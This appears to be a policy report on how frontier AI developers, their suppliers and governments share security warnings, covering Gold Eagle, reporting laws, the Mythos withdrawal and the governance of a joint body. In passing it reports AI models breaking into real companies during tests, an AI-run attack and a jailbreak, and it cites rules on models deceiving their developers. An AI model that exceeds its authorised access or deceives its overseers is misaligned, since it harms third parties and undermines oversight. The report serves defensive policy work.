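Frontier developers have kept sharing too. The Forum reported exchanges among its members in February 2026 but gave no monthly figures, so members may have shared less during the lapse. Three developers also announced a plan to share information about distillation without waiting for the guidance the Forum wanted.

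Legal doubt probably affects how quickly companies share warnings and what the warnings say more than whether companies share at all. The Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers before the members signed. Lawyers can approve a list of malicious addresses in advance, but they may want to read each capability result before the company shares it. That delay could be harmful if another developer is about to release a model with the same ability.

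CISA could use the 2025 lapse to measure the effect by comparing the number of indicators that companies submitted during those six weeks with the numbers before and after. It would have to allow for the federal shutdown, which covered the same period and could have reduced submissions even if no company was worried about the law.

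## What companies tell governments

The 2015 Act protects companies that share threat information with the US government but does not require them to share it. Since 2025 the government has proposed or opened several voluntary channels for AI security, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some reports. Unlike a developer's rivals, a government can, for example, check a warning against secret intelligence or alert thousands of hospitals. Governments can also order a product off the market, which gives developers a reason to be careful about what they report.

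### The AI-ISAC

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to set up the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry, and would share information about AI security threats across all critical infrastructure. Banks and hospitals that use AI would therefore have as much reason to join as the companies that build it.

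The information technology sector already had an information-sharing centre, and IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using existing bodies. In October 2025 a private organisation called AI-ISAC launched, according to the announcement *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (KTLA, 2025). It was separate from the planned centre, which officials were still designing.

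On 3 February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that agencies were exchanging a "pre-decisional memo" on the AI-ISAC, with several options and no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen wanted to avoid copying private groups or designing the center so poorly that industry would later build its own. Developers already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. The government does not appear to have announced a launch date, members or a budget for the AI-ISAC since February, but it has given parts of the center's job to newer projects.

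### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The largest of these projects is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The models now find flaws faster than people can sort them, and different teams often report the same one. President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up with the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. Gold Eagle launched on 14 July.

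If a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that many hospitals use, the developer can submit a report to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and merges duplicates. Gold Eagle then sends selected reports to VINCE, a website for coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has run VINCE since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Software makers, infrastructure operators and government agencies should then receive advice on what to fix first, but Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to install a patch.

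Published accounts disagree about whether Gold Eagle and VINCE are separate systems. K&L Gates describes separate platforms, while GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places Gold Eagle inside VINCE. Under CISA's guidance, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), large volumes of AI-found flaws go to Gold Eagle and traditional reports still go to VINCE. Companies should report active attacks elsewhere.

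The administration has not explained how Gold Eagle ranks flaws. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center already use a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which replaces a numerical score with a series of questions. In its version, CISA considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attack can run automatically, how much control it gives the attacker, and how badly it could affect essential services and the public. CISA then chooses one of four decisions: "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act".

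In the invented case of the altered firmware, an attacker had already taken control of a chip, so the flaw would probably rate "Act". The memory flaw that Alder found before anyone exploited it would probably rate only "Track", the lowest level. This ranking makes sense for a hospital deciding which patch to install first, but it is less suitable for frontier developers because they would want to hear early about an unexploited flaw in a chip they all use.

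Alder might still find VINCE useful. The executive order refers to software, but CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* covers hardware too, and VINCE accepts anonymous reports. Alder could tell the chip maker about the flaw through a neutral coordinator, without revealing to its cloud provider which customer found it. Birch and Cedar would probably have to wait for the public bulletin unless the coordinator brought them in. Jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities fit neither system well, because usually no software maker can patch them.

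The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with CISA and the Defense Department. Its partners include open-source organisations and infrastructure companies that the White House (2026) did not name in its launch statement. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would look for flaws using closed models from frontier developers, including Anthropic's Mythos (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). Developers therefore take part mainly by supplying tools and findings, and only secondarily as companies that need warnings.

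### Doubts about the clearinghouse

A month after the launch, Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if the government ran it well. But she said the CERT Coordination Center had too few analysts. A small shortage of analysts can cause long delays. If 1,000 reports arrived each week, software discarded half, and analysts could handle 400, the backlog would grow by 100 a week. After a year it would hold 5,200 reports, or 13 weeks of work.

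More money could fix this, but it is unclear where it would come from. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request clearinghouse funding for fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress made responsible for this work and which has since lost many staff. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have all started projects to coordinate fixes. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's makers and to use Gold Eagle for flaws that need national coordination. These critics work for security companies, some of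 which offer alternatives, but their point about reporting habits is persuasive, and it matters because Gold Eagle can merge duplicate reports only if it receives both.

The bottleneck may be patching flaws rather than finding them. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived, on average, seven days after attackers began exploiting a flaw. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the clearinghouse could discover more problems than it solves unless its designers build it around patching.

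A central store of unpatched flaws would also be extremely valuable to a thief. Treasury, the lead agency, has already had a system breached, and members of Congress then questioned financial regulators about their defences (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). That breach does not show that Gold Eagle is insecure, especially since Carnegie Mellon, not Treasury, hosts VINCE.

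Carnegie Mellon's role helps with confidentiality because the institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center is a federally funded research centre. Such centres must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, which no cloud provider could promise. However, the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, so a developer may want to ask who else can see its report.

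Companies also worry about legal exposure. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reported a lawyer's warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over flaws it submitted. K&L Gates was unsure whether a report sent through a university's website would count as sharing with the federal government under the 2015 Act. This should be the easiest of these doubts to settle, because the agencies could publish clear terms for participants.

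### The task force and the accord

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Washington Examiner reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the force. A month later, CISA was absent from public discussions of the force, and experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) thought this could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

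The force has not announced a sharing channel of its own. EconoTimes reported that its November meeting on reports of AI-powered attacks also covered standards for AI developers. An intelligence chief could give developers better access to classified warnings, but companies may be slower to admit mistakes to a group that is writing standards for them.

On 29 September, five days before Trump announced the force, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police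 yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the government was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

None of these accounts describes a duty to warn other companies. The accord could still help indirectly, because an auditor might notice that a company had failed to pass on a serious finding. Nvidia is the only signatory whose main business is supplying the others, so its auditor could examine how quickly it warns customers about flaws in its chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply several of the signatories and also train models, did not sign.

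### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In spring 2026 Anthropic delayed the wider release of Mythos 5 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected defenders access first. On 12 June the US government made the company withdraw both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a "narrow, nonuniversal jailbreak". The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on 30 June.

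*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) blames the episode on missing procedures, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information. It says the two sides made up rules as they went along without a "shared factual basis".

Anthropic described the jailbreak as "nonuniversal", meaning that it works on only some forbidden requests. Government and company testers could have settled some of the facts by agreeing on 200 forbidden requests and trying the jailbreak on each. Six successes would have supported Anthropic's description, while 150 would have refuted it. But even six might be too many if one gave an attacker a way into a power grid. The two sides may also have disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, which an information-sharing centre cannot resolve.

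The withdrawal also came at a bad time, seven weeks before the 1 August deadline for two measures in Executive Order 14409. The order had called for a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The Commerce Department already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them in May by agreeing to share early models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

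The order stated that its voluntary scheme did not authorise mandatory licensing, but this did not stop the government from using other powers. A developer that finds a serious jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that reporting it to officials could cost weeks of sales. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress examine how the episode affects companies' compliance with the order.

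### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Developers and the government worked together more smoothly six months later. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the names of the algorithms and their own methods.

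Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards. The US government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery was valid and saw no immediate threat, according to The Record. So at least two governments could prepare before the public knew.

This case was easier than the June dispute. Government mathematicians could check the result without studying Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The weaknesses were in other people's systems, and finding them made the two companies look capable. The case is therefore weak evidence that a developer would be as quick to report the theft of its own weights.

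Telling one government first can also delay notice to cloud providers and chip makers, which need it as much as the government does if the weaknesses affect their systems. These companies use cryptography to protect customers' data and to check that firmware is genuine, and they may need months to replace it on a large number of machines. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so others may soon do the same, and secrecy will probably protect slower organisations only for a limited time.

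### Reports the law requires

The table compares the main reporting duties as of December 2026. California's law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would cover the company behind the hypothetical training run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, in urgent cases | Exempt from the state's public-records law |
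| New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state may withhold trade secrets and sensitive security details |
| EU AI Act, duty in force since 2 August 2025 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets |
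| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of weights | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same |
| CIRCIA, final rule pending | A substantial cyber incident at a covered infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | Exempt from FOIA; regulators may not base enforcement on the report alone |

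The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Most large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused. Meta must still report serious incidents under the Act, but the code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it.

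Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Its duties depend on a rule that CISA proposed in 2024 and has not yet finalized. Industry groups objected to the rule's scope, and the administration delayed the final version until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. The draft would cover larger companies in existing infrastructure sectors, so it would probably include the big cloud providers and most frontier developers as part of the information technology sector.

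### Whether a supplier's failure counts

The AI laws require the developer to report, while the draft CIRCIA rule requires the company that suffers the attack to report. The next table applies these rules to four events, assuming that nobody is injured. New York's law would probably give the same results as California's.

| Event | California | EU code | Draft CIRCIA rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a flaw in a rented chip to copy Cedar's model weights | No | Probably, within 5 days | Probably, within 72 hours |
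| A cloud provider's faulty settings take several developers offline for 15 hours | No | Almost certainly not | Probably not, since nobody attacked |
| Alder finds a chip flaw that nobody has exploited | No | No | No |
| A developer's model breaks into another company during a test | Probably not | Possibly | The victim might have to report, but not the developer |

California's SB 53 covers stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so Cedar could have its most capable model stolen and not have to tell the state. The draft federal rule is better suited to shared suppliers because it explicitly covers break-ins through a cloud provider or a compromised supply chain.

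European law also puts some duties directly on suppliers. Under NIS2, a cloud provider must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products, including chips, to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours and to inform affected users. If the chip maker in the invented firmware case sold the chip in the EU, it would have had to report soon after learning of the attack. But a developer that rents the chip may not count as its user, so the maker might warn only the cloud provider.

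No rule in the table covers the unexploited chip flaw, and in most cases none covers an ordinary cloud outage, even one that stops several developers' work at once. Developers will have to get warnings about both through contracts or voluntary channels.

### How a duty to report can discourage sharing

Most time limits for reporting an incident start when a company discovers it or decides that one has occurred. Suppose Cedar sees odd network traffic and thinks it is probably harmless. If Cedar discusses the traffic with Birch, it may learn that the traffic was part of a break-in, and the time limit will start. Its message to Birch could also be used as evidence that Cedar knew about the problem on Monday, though it didn't tell the authorities until Friday. Cedar's lawyers might tell its engineers not to ask Birch about the traffic.

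The same problem affects searches for old incidents. After reading OpenAI's public account, Anthropic searched its own test records and found three break-ins. A company that faced penalties for late reports might have been less eager to look. Nobody has measured this effect under the new AI laws, and it is probably small in California, where few events qualify.

Supporters of mandatory reports reply that companies leave embarrassing information out of voluntary ones. The summer's test incidents partly support this claim. Meta confirmed its case only after a news report, but Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed. However many incidents companies disclose, outsiders cannot tell from those disclosures how many others stayed hidden.

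A good system would legally require companies to report serious events, such as stolen weights, even if no one is injured, and let them report near misses voluntarily. The law should also state that asking a rival for help does not by itself prove that a reportable incident has occurred. Keeping reports separate from enforcement would help too.

Developers would have more reason to report if they got something useful back. California's emergency office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which is too slow to serve as a warning. CIRCIA, by contrast, requires CISA to review reports of continuing threats immediately and pass on anonymised indicators. If the final rule keeps the draft's broad coverage, indicators from one company's report could reach another in time to be useful.

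### A fusion centre for AI threats

Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre, where government and company analysts would combine what they know. "Fusion centre" is a term from counterterrorism and policing. Hersman is mainly concerned about biological weapons. Companies have established ways to report cyberattacks, which are common, but attempts to misuse AI for biology are rare and most intelligence about them is classified. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has similarly called for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

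Developers hold the rest of the evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute, argued for more sharing with the government, citing an attack that Anthropic's own monitoring had detected and in which people played only a supervisory role (CNAS 2026).

Combining a developer's flags with secret intelligence could help identify dangerous users. Suppose that ten of a million users want to build a weapon. A developer's filter catches nearly all ten but also flags 0.1% of the harmless users, or about 1,000 people, so only about 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. If secret intelligence could rule out 99% of the harmless people flagged without ruling out the dangerous ones, about 20 people would remain, roughly half of them dangerous, and analysts could investigate each one. These figures are illustrative, and real intelligence would seldom be so precise.

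Such a centre would have to limit what it learned about the other thousand people, most of them students and scientists. Few employees at a developer would have security clearances, and those who did might be unable to tell their engineers why a safeguard needed changing. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low after the June dispute. The centre would be more likely to gain trust if it started with a small exchange on biological threats than if it collected information on every kind of AI risk.

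A fusion centre would help less with problems in shared chips and clouds, because warnings about these problems are mostly unclassified and the people who can act on them work at suppliers. The Congressional Research Service noted that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 already directs the NSA's AI Security Center and other agencies to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include sharing information.

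### AI as critical infrastructure

In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI the United States' seventeenth critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The sector would include frontier models, data centres, AI chips and the platforms that run models (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Companies in the sector could receive free security tools, help with incidents and more specific intelligence.

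The proposal's main advantage is that it treats developers and their suppliers as one system. It could also include companies such as specialist cloud providers, which matter greatly to AI but little to most other industries. A single attack on these companies could affect finance, energy and government services at once.

The designation would not by itself oblige Nvidia or Amazon to warn a developer about a flaw. The new sector would also have many more chip, data centre and software companies than frontier developers, so the ten or so developers would still need a smaller group to share their most sensitive findings. ANCHOR-CI, the government's new system of industry councils, could probably bring developers and suppliers together without a new sector.

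Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to get this designation eventually, perhaps within an existing sector, but predicts that agencies will fight over which one leads. The Treasury already runs Gold Eagle, the Commerce Department tests models, and the intelligence director heads the task force. A developer with an urgent warning needs one office that will receive it and alert the other agencies. Congress or the White House could name that office without waiting for the designation.

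## Who belongs, who decides and who pays

Even if the government named one office to receive urgent warnings, frontier developers and their suppliers would still have to decide which companies exchange warnings, who sets the rules and who pays the staff. They could join an existing centre such as IT-ISAC, wait for the AI-ISAC, build on the Frontier Model Forum, or set up a body in which developers and suppliers both have seats.

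### Four structures

| Structure | Who could join | Who would vote | Who would pay | Shared risks it would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing centre, such as IT-ISAC | Technology companies of many kinds | The wider membership, with frontier developers in a small minority | Members | Ordinary attacks, software flaws, break-ins at vendors |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided, but the plan covers all critical sectors | Undecided | Undecided | Attacks on AI systems wherever companies use them; supplier faults only if suppliers take part |
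| Club of developers, such as the Forum | Companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Developers | Developers | Jailbreaks, capabilities of concern, attempts to steal models |
| Joint body | Developers and the suppliers they cannot quickly replace | Both groups | Both groups | Chip and cloud faults, and most of what the club sees |

The Frontier Model Forum is the only one of these that already has frontier developers exchanging warnings under a signed agreement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined it as developers, not as cloud providers. The Forum keeps the agreement's scope narrow so that it can bring together the teams working on specific risks from models, and an engineer who repairs Google's data centre network would probably not be among them. Nvidia, Oracle and TSMC are not members.

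SAFE, the exchange that Nvidia's alliance proposed, is the nearest thing to a joint body, but its draft mostly covers what AI systems do.

### IT-ISAC's objection

IT-ISAC argues that the government does not need a new centre, because AI is one of many tools that attackers use and nobody has set up separate centres for phishing or malware. It says members need someone to assess all threats together and tell them which to deal with first. IT-ISAC already discusses AI in its technical committee and special interest groups, and it exchanges warnings with other sectors through the National Council of ISACs. Officials can send intelligence about AI-driven attacks to the existing centres now.

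This argument is persuasive for criminals who use AI to write better phishing emails, because a bank defends itself in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email. But frontier developers also need warnings about attacks on AI systems and about AI systems that act without permission. When models broke into real companies during tests in 2026, a centre could not have tracked a criminal group's methods, because no such group was involved.

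ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), which is behind the proposal to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, answers IT-ISAC's argument more fully, though it does not mention it. The report points out that data poisoning, distillation and supply chain tampering exploit features of AI that ordinary software lacks. Only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a weakness in one model can spread to the software built on it. The Forum likewise considers its chosen risks hard to handle through channels designed for AI in general.

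These points show that someone needs to employ specialist analysts, but the analysts could work for IT-ISAC. The sector ARI proposes is also so broad that a centre for all of it would struggle, as IT-ISAC does, to give ten developers the attention they need. Matt Hayden, the former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that the space and cloud computing industries had made similar cases for their own designation.

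IT-ISAC has an interest in opposing a competitor. It could address much of the criticism by hosting a small, closed group for frontier developers and their suppliers, roughly as the financial sector's centre did for its largest banks.

### Why eight banks wanted a smaller centre

FS-ISAC, a non-profit founded in 1999, relies on its member firms for funding. By 2020 it had nearly 7,000 members (FS-ISAC, *FSARC to become ARC and expand focus on resiliency*, 2020). An executive from one member, the Intercontinental Exchange, chaired its board, and a full-time chief executive ran the organisation. A small credit union and JPMorgan Chase can both use a list of malicious addresses, but only a few banks run systems whose failure could disrupt payments across the country.

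The US government had already identified those banks under an executive order of February 2013, which told officials to list companies where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The listed companies became known as Section 9 firms, after the part of the order that required the list. Eight banks, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, learned in 2016 that they were on it. That October they launched the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). FS-ISAC's chief of staff told CyberScoop that the designation had contributed to the decision (*Big banks form new cyber resilience center*).

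The banks wanted to share more information among the designated firms, work more closely with the government, and analyze systemic risk (threats to the whole financial system) in more depth. FSARC set its own membership criteria, raised its own money and governed itself. It used FS-ISAC's facilities at first, and an executive from Bank of America and another from JPMorgan ran it temporarily. FS-ISAC (2016) promised to pass FSARC's findings to all its members, so smaller banks would benefit from work they had not paid for.

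In October 2020 FS-ISAC spun FSARC out as the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), which also admitted energy companies. Its board chair came from Bank of America. The chief executive of Southern Company, an electricity company, sat on the executive committee, as did FS-ISAC's chairman. ARC said at the launch that it would later admit designated companies from other sectors.

### How ARC maps common dependencies

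ARC's intelligence director, Chris Button, explained in AFCEA's *Bridging the Gap Between the IC and Private Assets of National Importance* that ARC aims to protect the functions companies perform for the country, such as settling payments, more than the companies themselves. A risk committee examines and ranks the members' critical systems, assets and functions. ARC then draws up a risk register, which lists the dangers to the most important ones. Its analysts study the systems behind each function, down to the software and hardware, and recommend ways to make them more resilient. ARC also explains these systems to intelligence agencies, so that an agency that learns of a planned attack on an obscure product will know why the product matters.

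To do this, ARC has to know how members have set up their systems and which vendors they use. Button said it protects these details with anonymity, encryption and, for the most sensitive matters, one-to-one arrangements. It tries to collect "just enough information" for the analysis.

Alder, Birch and Cedar could use the same method for a function such as answering customers' requests. Suppose all three depend on one family of chips, and two also use the same company to filter their web traffic. Each year there is a 2% chance that a chip flaw stops all three for ten weeks. The filter fails twice a year for six hours each time. The expected annual losses are:

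- Chip: 3 developers × 10 weeks × 0.02 = 0.6 developer-weeks
- Filter: 2 developers × 2 failures × 6/168 of a week = about 0.14 developer-weeks

The chip therefore ranks first, although the developers would know much more about the filter's failures. The figures are invented, and ARC may score risks differently. But no developer could have produced this ranking alone, because it would not have known what its rivals used.

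### What ARC has achieved

The clearest public evidence comes from Project Indigo, a pilot in which FSARC gave information to US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. CyberScoop's *Inside ‘Project Indigo,’ the quiet info-sharing program* reports that the project began in 2017 with briefings on risks to payment systems and exercises that Cyber Command observed. FSARC later gave Cyber Command two samples of anonymised threat information. In one case it sent indicators connected with North Korea, some of which came from public sources. The eight large banks had a strong common interest, their own centre and a willing government partner, but a person familiar with the project said they were not yet willing to share enough to be truly useful to Cyber Command.

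The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) found that some sectors had created their own bodies to analyse systemic risk, but government officials had struggled to use the results and sometimes duplicated the work. The committee did not name ARC, though the description fits it. Experts from JPMorgan and Southern Company helped with the report, which may explain why it criticised the government more than the companies.

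ARC's members evidently still think it worth paying for. Its income was $11.8 million in 2021, $11.7 million in 2022 and $9.4 million in 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Analysis And Resilience Center For Systemic Risk Inc*. The fall of about a fifth in 2023 shows the risk of relying on a small group for money. Button said ARC's government partnerships had been crucial to members during recent attacks, but gave no example of an attack or outage that ARC's analysis had prevented.

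ARC's founders described its members as owners and operators of critical infrastructure, so ARC might study a bank's software vendor but would not normally give it a seat. The advisory committee also recommended identifying the most important operators first and considering their vendors afterwards. If a joint body for frontier AI developers took the same approach, it would leave out some of the suppliers best placed to fix a shared fault.

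A newer group does bring suppliers and customers together. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure launched in February 2026 with nine members, which it lists as AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. AT&T and Lumen provide communications that banks and power companies need, and both carriers need electricity. Utility Dive reported that the alliance's first priority is to analyse dependencies between sectors. An executive at Health-ISAC warned that duplicating or bypassing the existing information-sharing centres could confuse operators.

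JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, has since asked the heads of large banks and IT companies to join an expanded version that would deal with AI risks. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reported that Dimon aimed to finalise it by the end of 2026. The group could show developers how much a failure of their models would hurt everyone else. It would be less useful for finding flaws in the chips that run those models unless chip makers joined and agreed to discuss such flaws.

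### When a supplier is also a rival and an investor

Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage in a joint AI body than in the alliance, whose power companies do not compete with its banks. Suppose that Dogwood, a large cloud provider, trains its own models, rents machines to Alder and Birch, and owns 14% of Alder. Birch finds a flaw in Dogwood's network that lets one customer read another's data, and reports it to the joint body.

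As a supplier, Dogwood would probably like to fix the flaw before anyone hears about it. As a rival, it would gain from knowing what Birch was training at the time. As an investor, it would want Alder protected first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply, compete with and invest in Anthropic.

#### Recusal

The body could require Dogwood to recuse itself when the others decide whom to warn and when. The recusal would have to be limited to that decision, because only Dogwood's engineers can repair the network and they would still need the technical details.

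In a small group, recusal can also leave a decision to the affected company's competitors. For example, if the Forum's six members voted on how to handle a break-in at Anthropic, and Anthropic recused itself along with its investors Amazon, Google and Microsoft, only its competitors OpenAI and Meta would be left to decide.

#### Separate seats

Another approach gives developers and suppliers separate groups of seats and requires a majority of each. For example, the developers could be the Forum's six members, and the suppliers could be Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. If companies could sit in both groups, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would hold half the developers' seats and three of the five suppliers' seats. Voting together, they could block any proposal and would need only one more developer to pass one.

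The body could prevent this by making each corporate group choose one side. If the three clouds chose to be suppliers, only Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI would remain as developers. The developer side would be small, but none of its members would vote on behalf of a cloud business. Membership would have to cover the whole corporate group. Otherwise, SpaceX could send xAI as a developer and SpaceXAI as a supplier.

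Requiring separate majorities of developers and suppliers suits decisions about rules and budgets, where neither group should be able to overrule the other. It would be dangerous for individual warnings, because suppliers could block reports about their own products.

#### Limits on votes

If votes depend on size or fees, large members can have more power than their share suggests. Suppose four members hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The largest member needs only one other member's support to pass a proposal, but the other three must all agree to pass one without it.

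The Banzhaf index measures a member's voting power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without that member. The largest member is decisive in six combinations and each of the others in two. The largest member therefore has half the total power with 40% of the votes, and the member with 25 votes has no more power than the one with 15.

Giving each corporate group one vote removes this distortion, but companies can still form blocs. Suppose SpaceX, Nvidia and Oracle joined the Forum's six members. Anthropic and the four members that have invested in it (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) would hold five of the nine votes. These companies compete and would often disagree, but all five could lose money if bad news about Anthropic came out. A two-thirds rule would require six votes, so the five could not win alone, but any four members could block a proposal.

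#### Staff who work for no member

The body can avoid many of these problems if members agree in advance which kinds of report require a warning and who must receive it, and permanent staff apply those rules without a member vote on each warning. When Birch reported the flaw, staff could give Dogwood perhaps 24 hours to correct factual errors. If an attack was already under way, staff could warn Alder and Birch immediately.

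ARC has a similar division. The 12 directors in its 2023 filing, other than the chief executive, received no pay from ARC, while its full-time executives did. FSARC's temporary leaders came from two member banks. Borrowed staff can get a new centre running quickly, but an engineer on loan from Dogwood would have the same conflict of interest as Dogwood's representative on the board.

Permanent staff are not completely independent either, because members fund their salaries and staff may hope to work for a member later. The body could require senior staff to wait a year before joining a member, appoint its director for a fixed term, and allow dismissal only with majorities of both developers and suppliers. Staff will also sometimes need help with a chip or model they do not understand. They could ask an engineer from a company with no stake in the case, though there may be no such company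 if the product is widely used.

Of these remedies, independent staff would help most with urgent warnings. The other three are better suited to the slower decisions that staff should not make alone, such as changing the rules or expelling a member.

### Who pays, and what they get for it

ARC gives a rough idea of the cost. It employed 19 people in 2022 and spent $11.2 million, most of it on pay, according to Intellispect's *Analysis And Resilience Center For Systemic Risk Inc*. If ten companies split that equally, each would pay about $1.1 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The sum would matter much more to a start-up, so how fees are set also affects who can join.

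| Source of money | Advantage | How it shifts influence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | No member can claim to have paid for a larger say | Towards large companies, because small ones may not be able to join |
| Fees that rise with revenue | Small developers can afford to join | Towards the largest payers, who can threaten to leave |
| Charges for each project | Members pay for work they value | Towards popular projects, and away from awkward questions about a supplier |
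| Suppliers pay most of the cost | Fees are small compared with their sales | Towards the companies whose faults the staff must report |
| Government grants | Small companies can take part cheaply | Towards officials, who can change the priorities or end the grant |

In its 2022 filing, ARC reported nearly all its income as payments for programmes and none as government grants or membership dues. Button said the Section 9 firms in finance and energy all fund ARC. Relying on members protects it from the kind of federal cut that hit MS-ISAC, but it still needs reserves, and its net assets at the end of 2022 would have covered less than three months' spending.

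The joint body could charge each company a fee that rises with its revenue, up to a fixed share of the body's budget. If one company paid 40% of the budget and left, a centre of ARC's size might lose seven or eight of its 19 staff. With a 15% cap it would lose about three. Requiring a year's notice would give the other companies time to replace the lost fees. Votes should not rise with fees, because the cap would then have to limit each company's voting power as well as the body's dependence on its money.

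Donations in kind carry similar risks. A cloud company might offer free computing, which would save money but leave the centre running on machines it might have to warn people about. An outage could then stop the centre from contacting its members when they needed it.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

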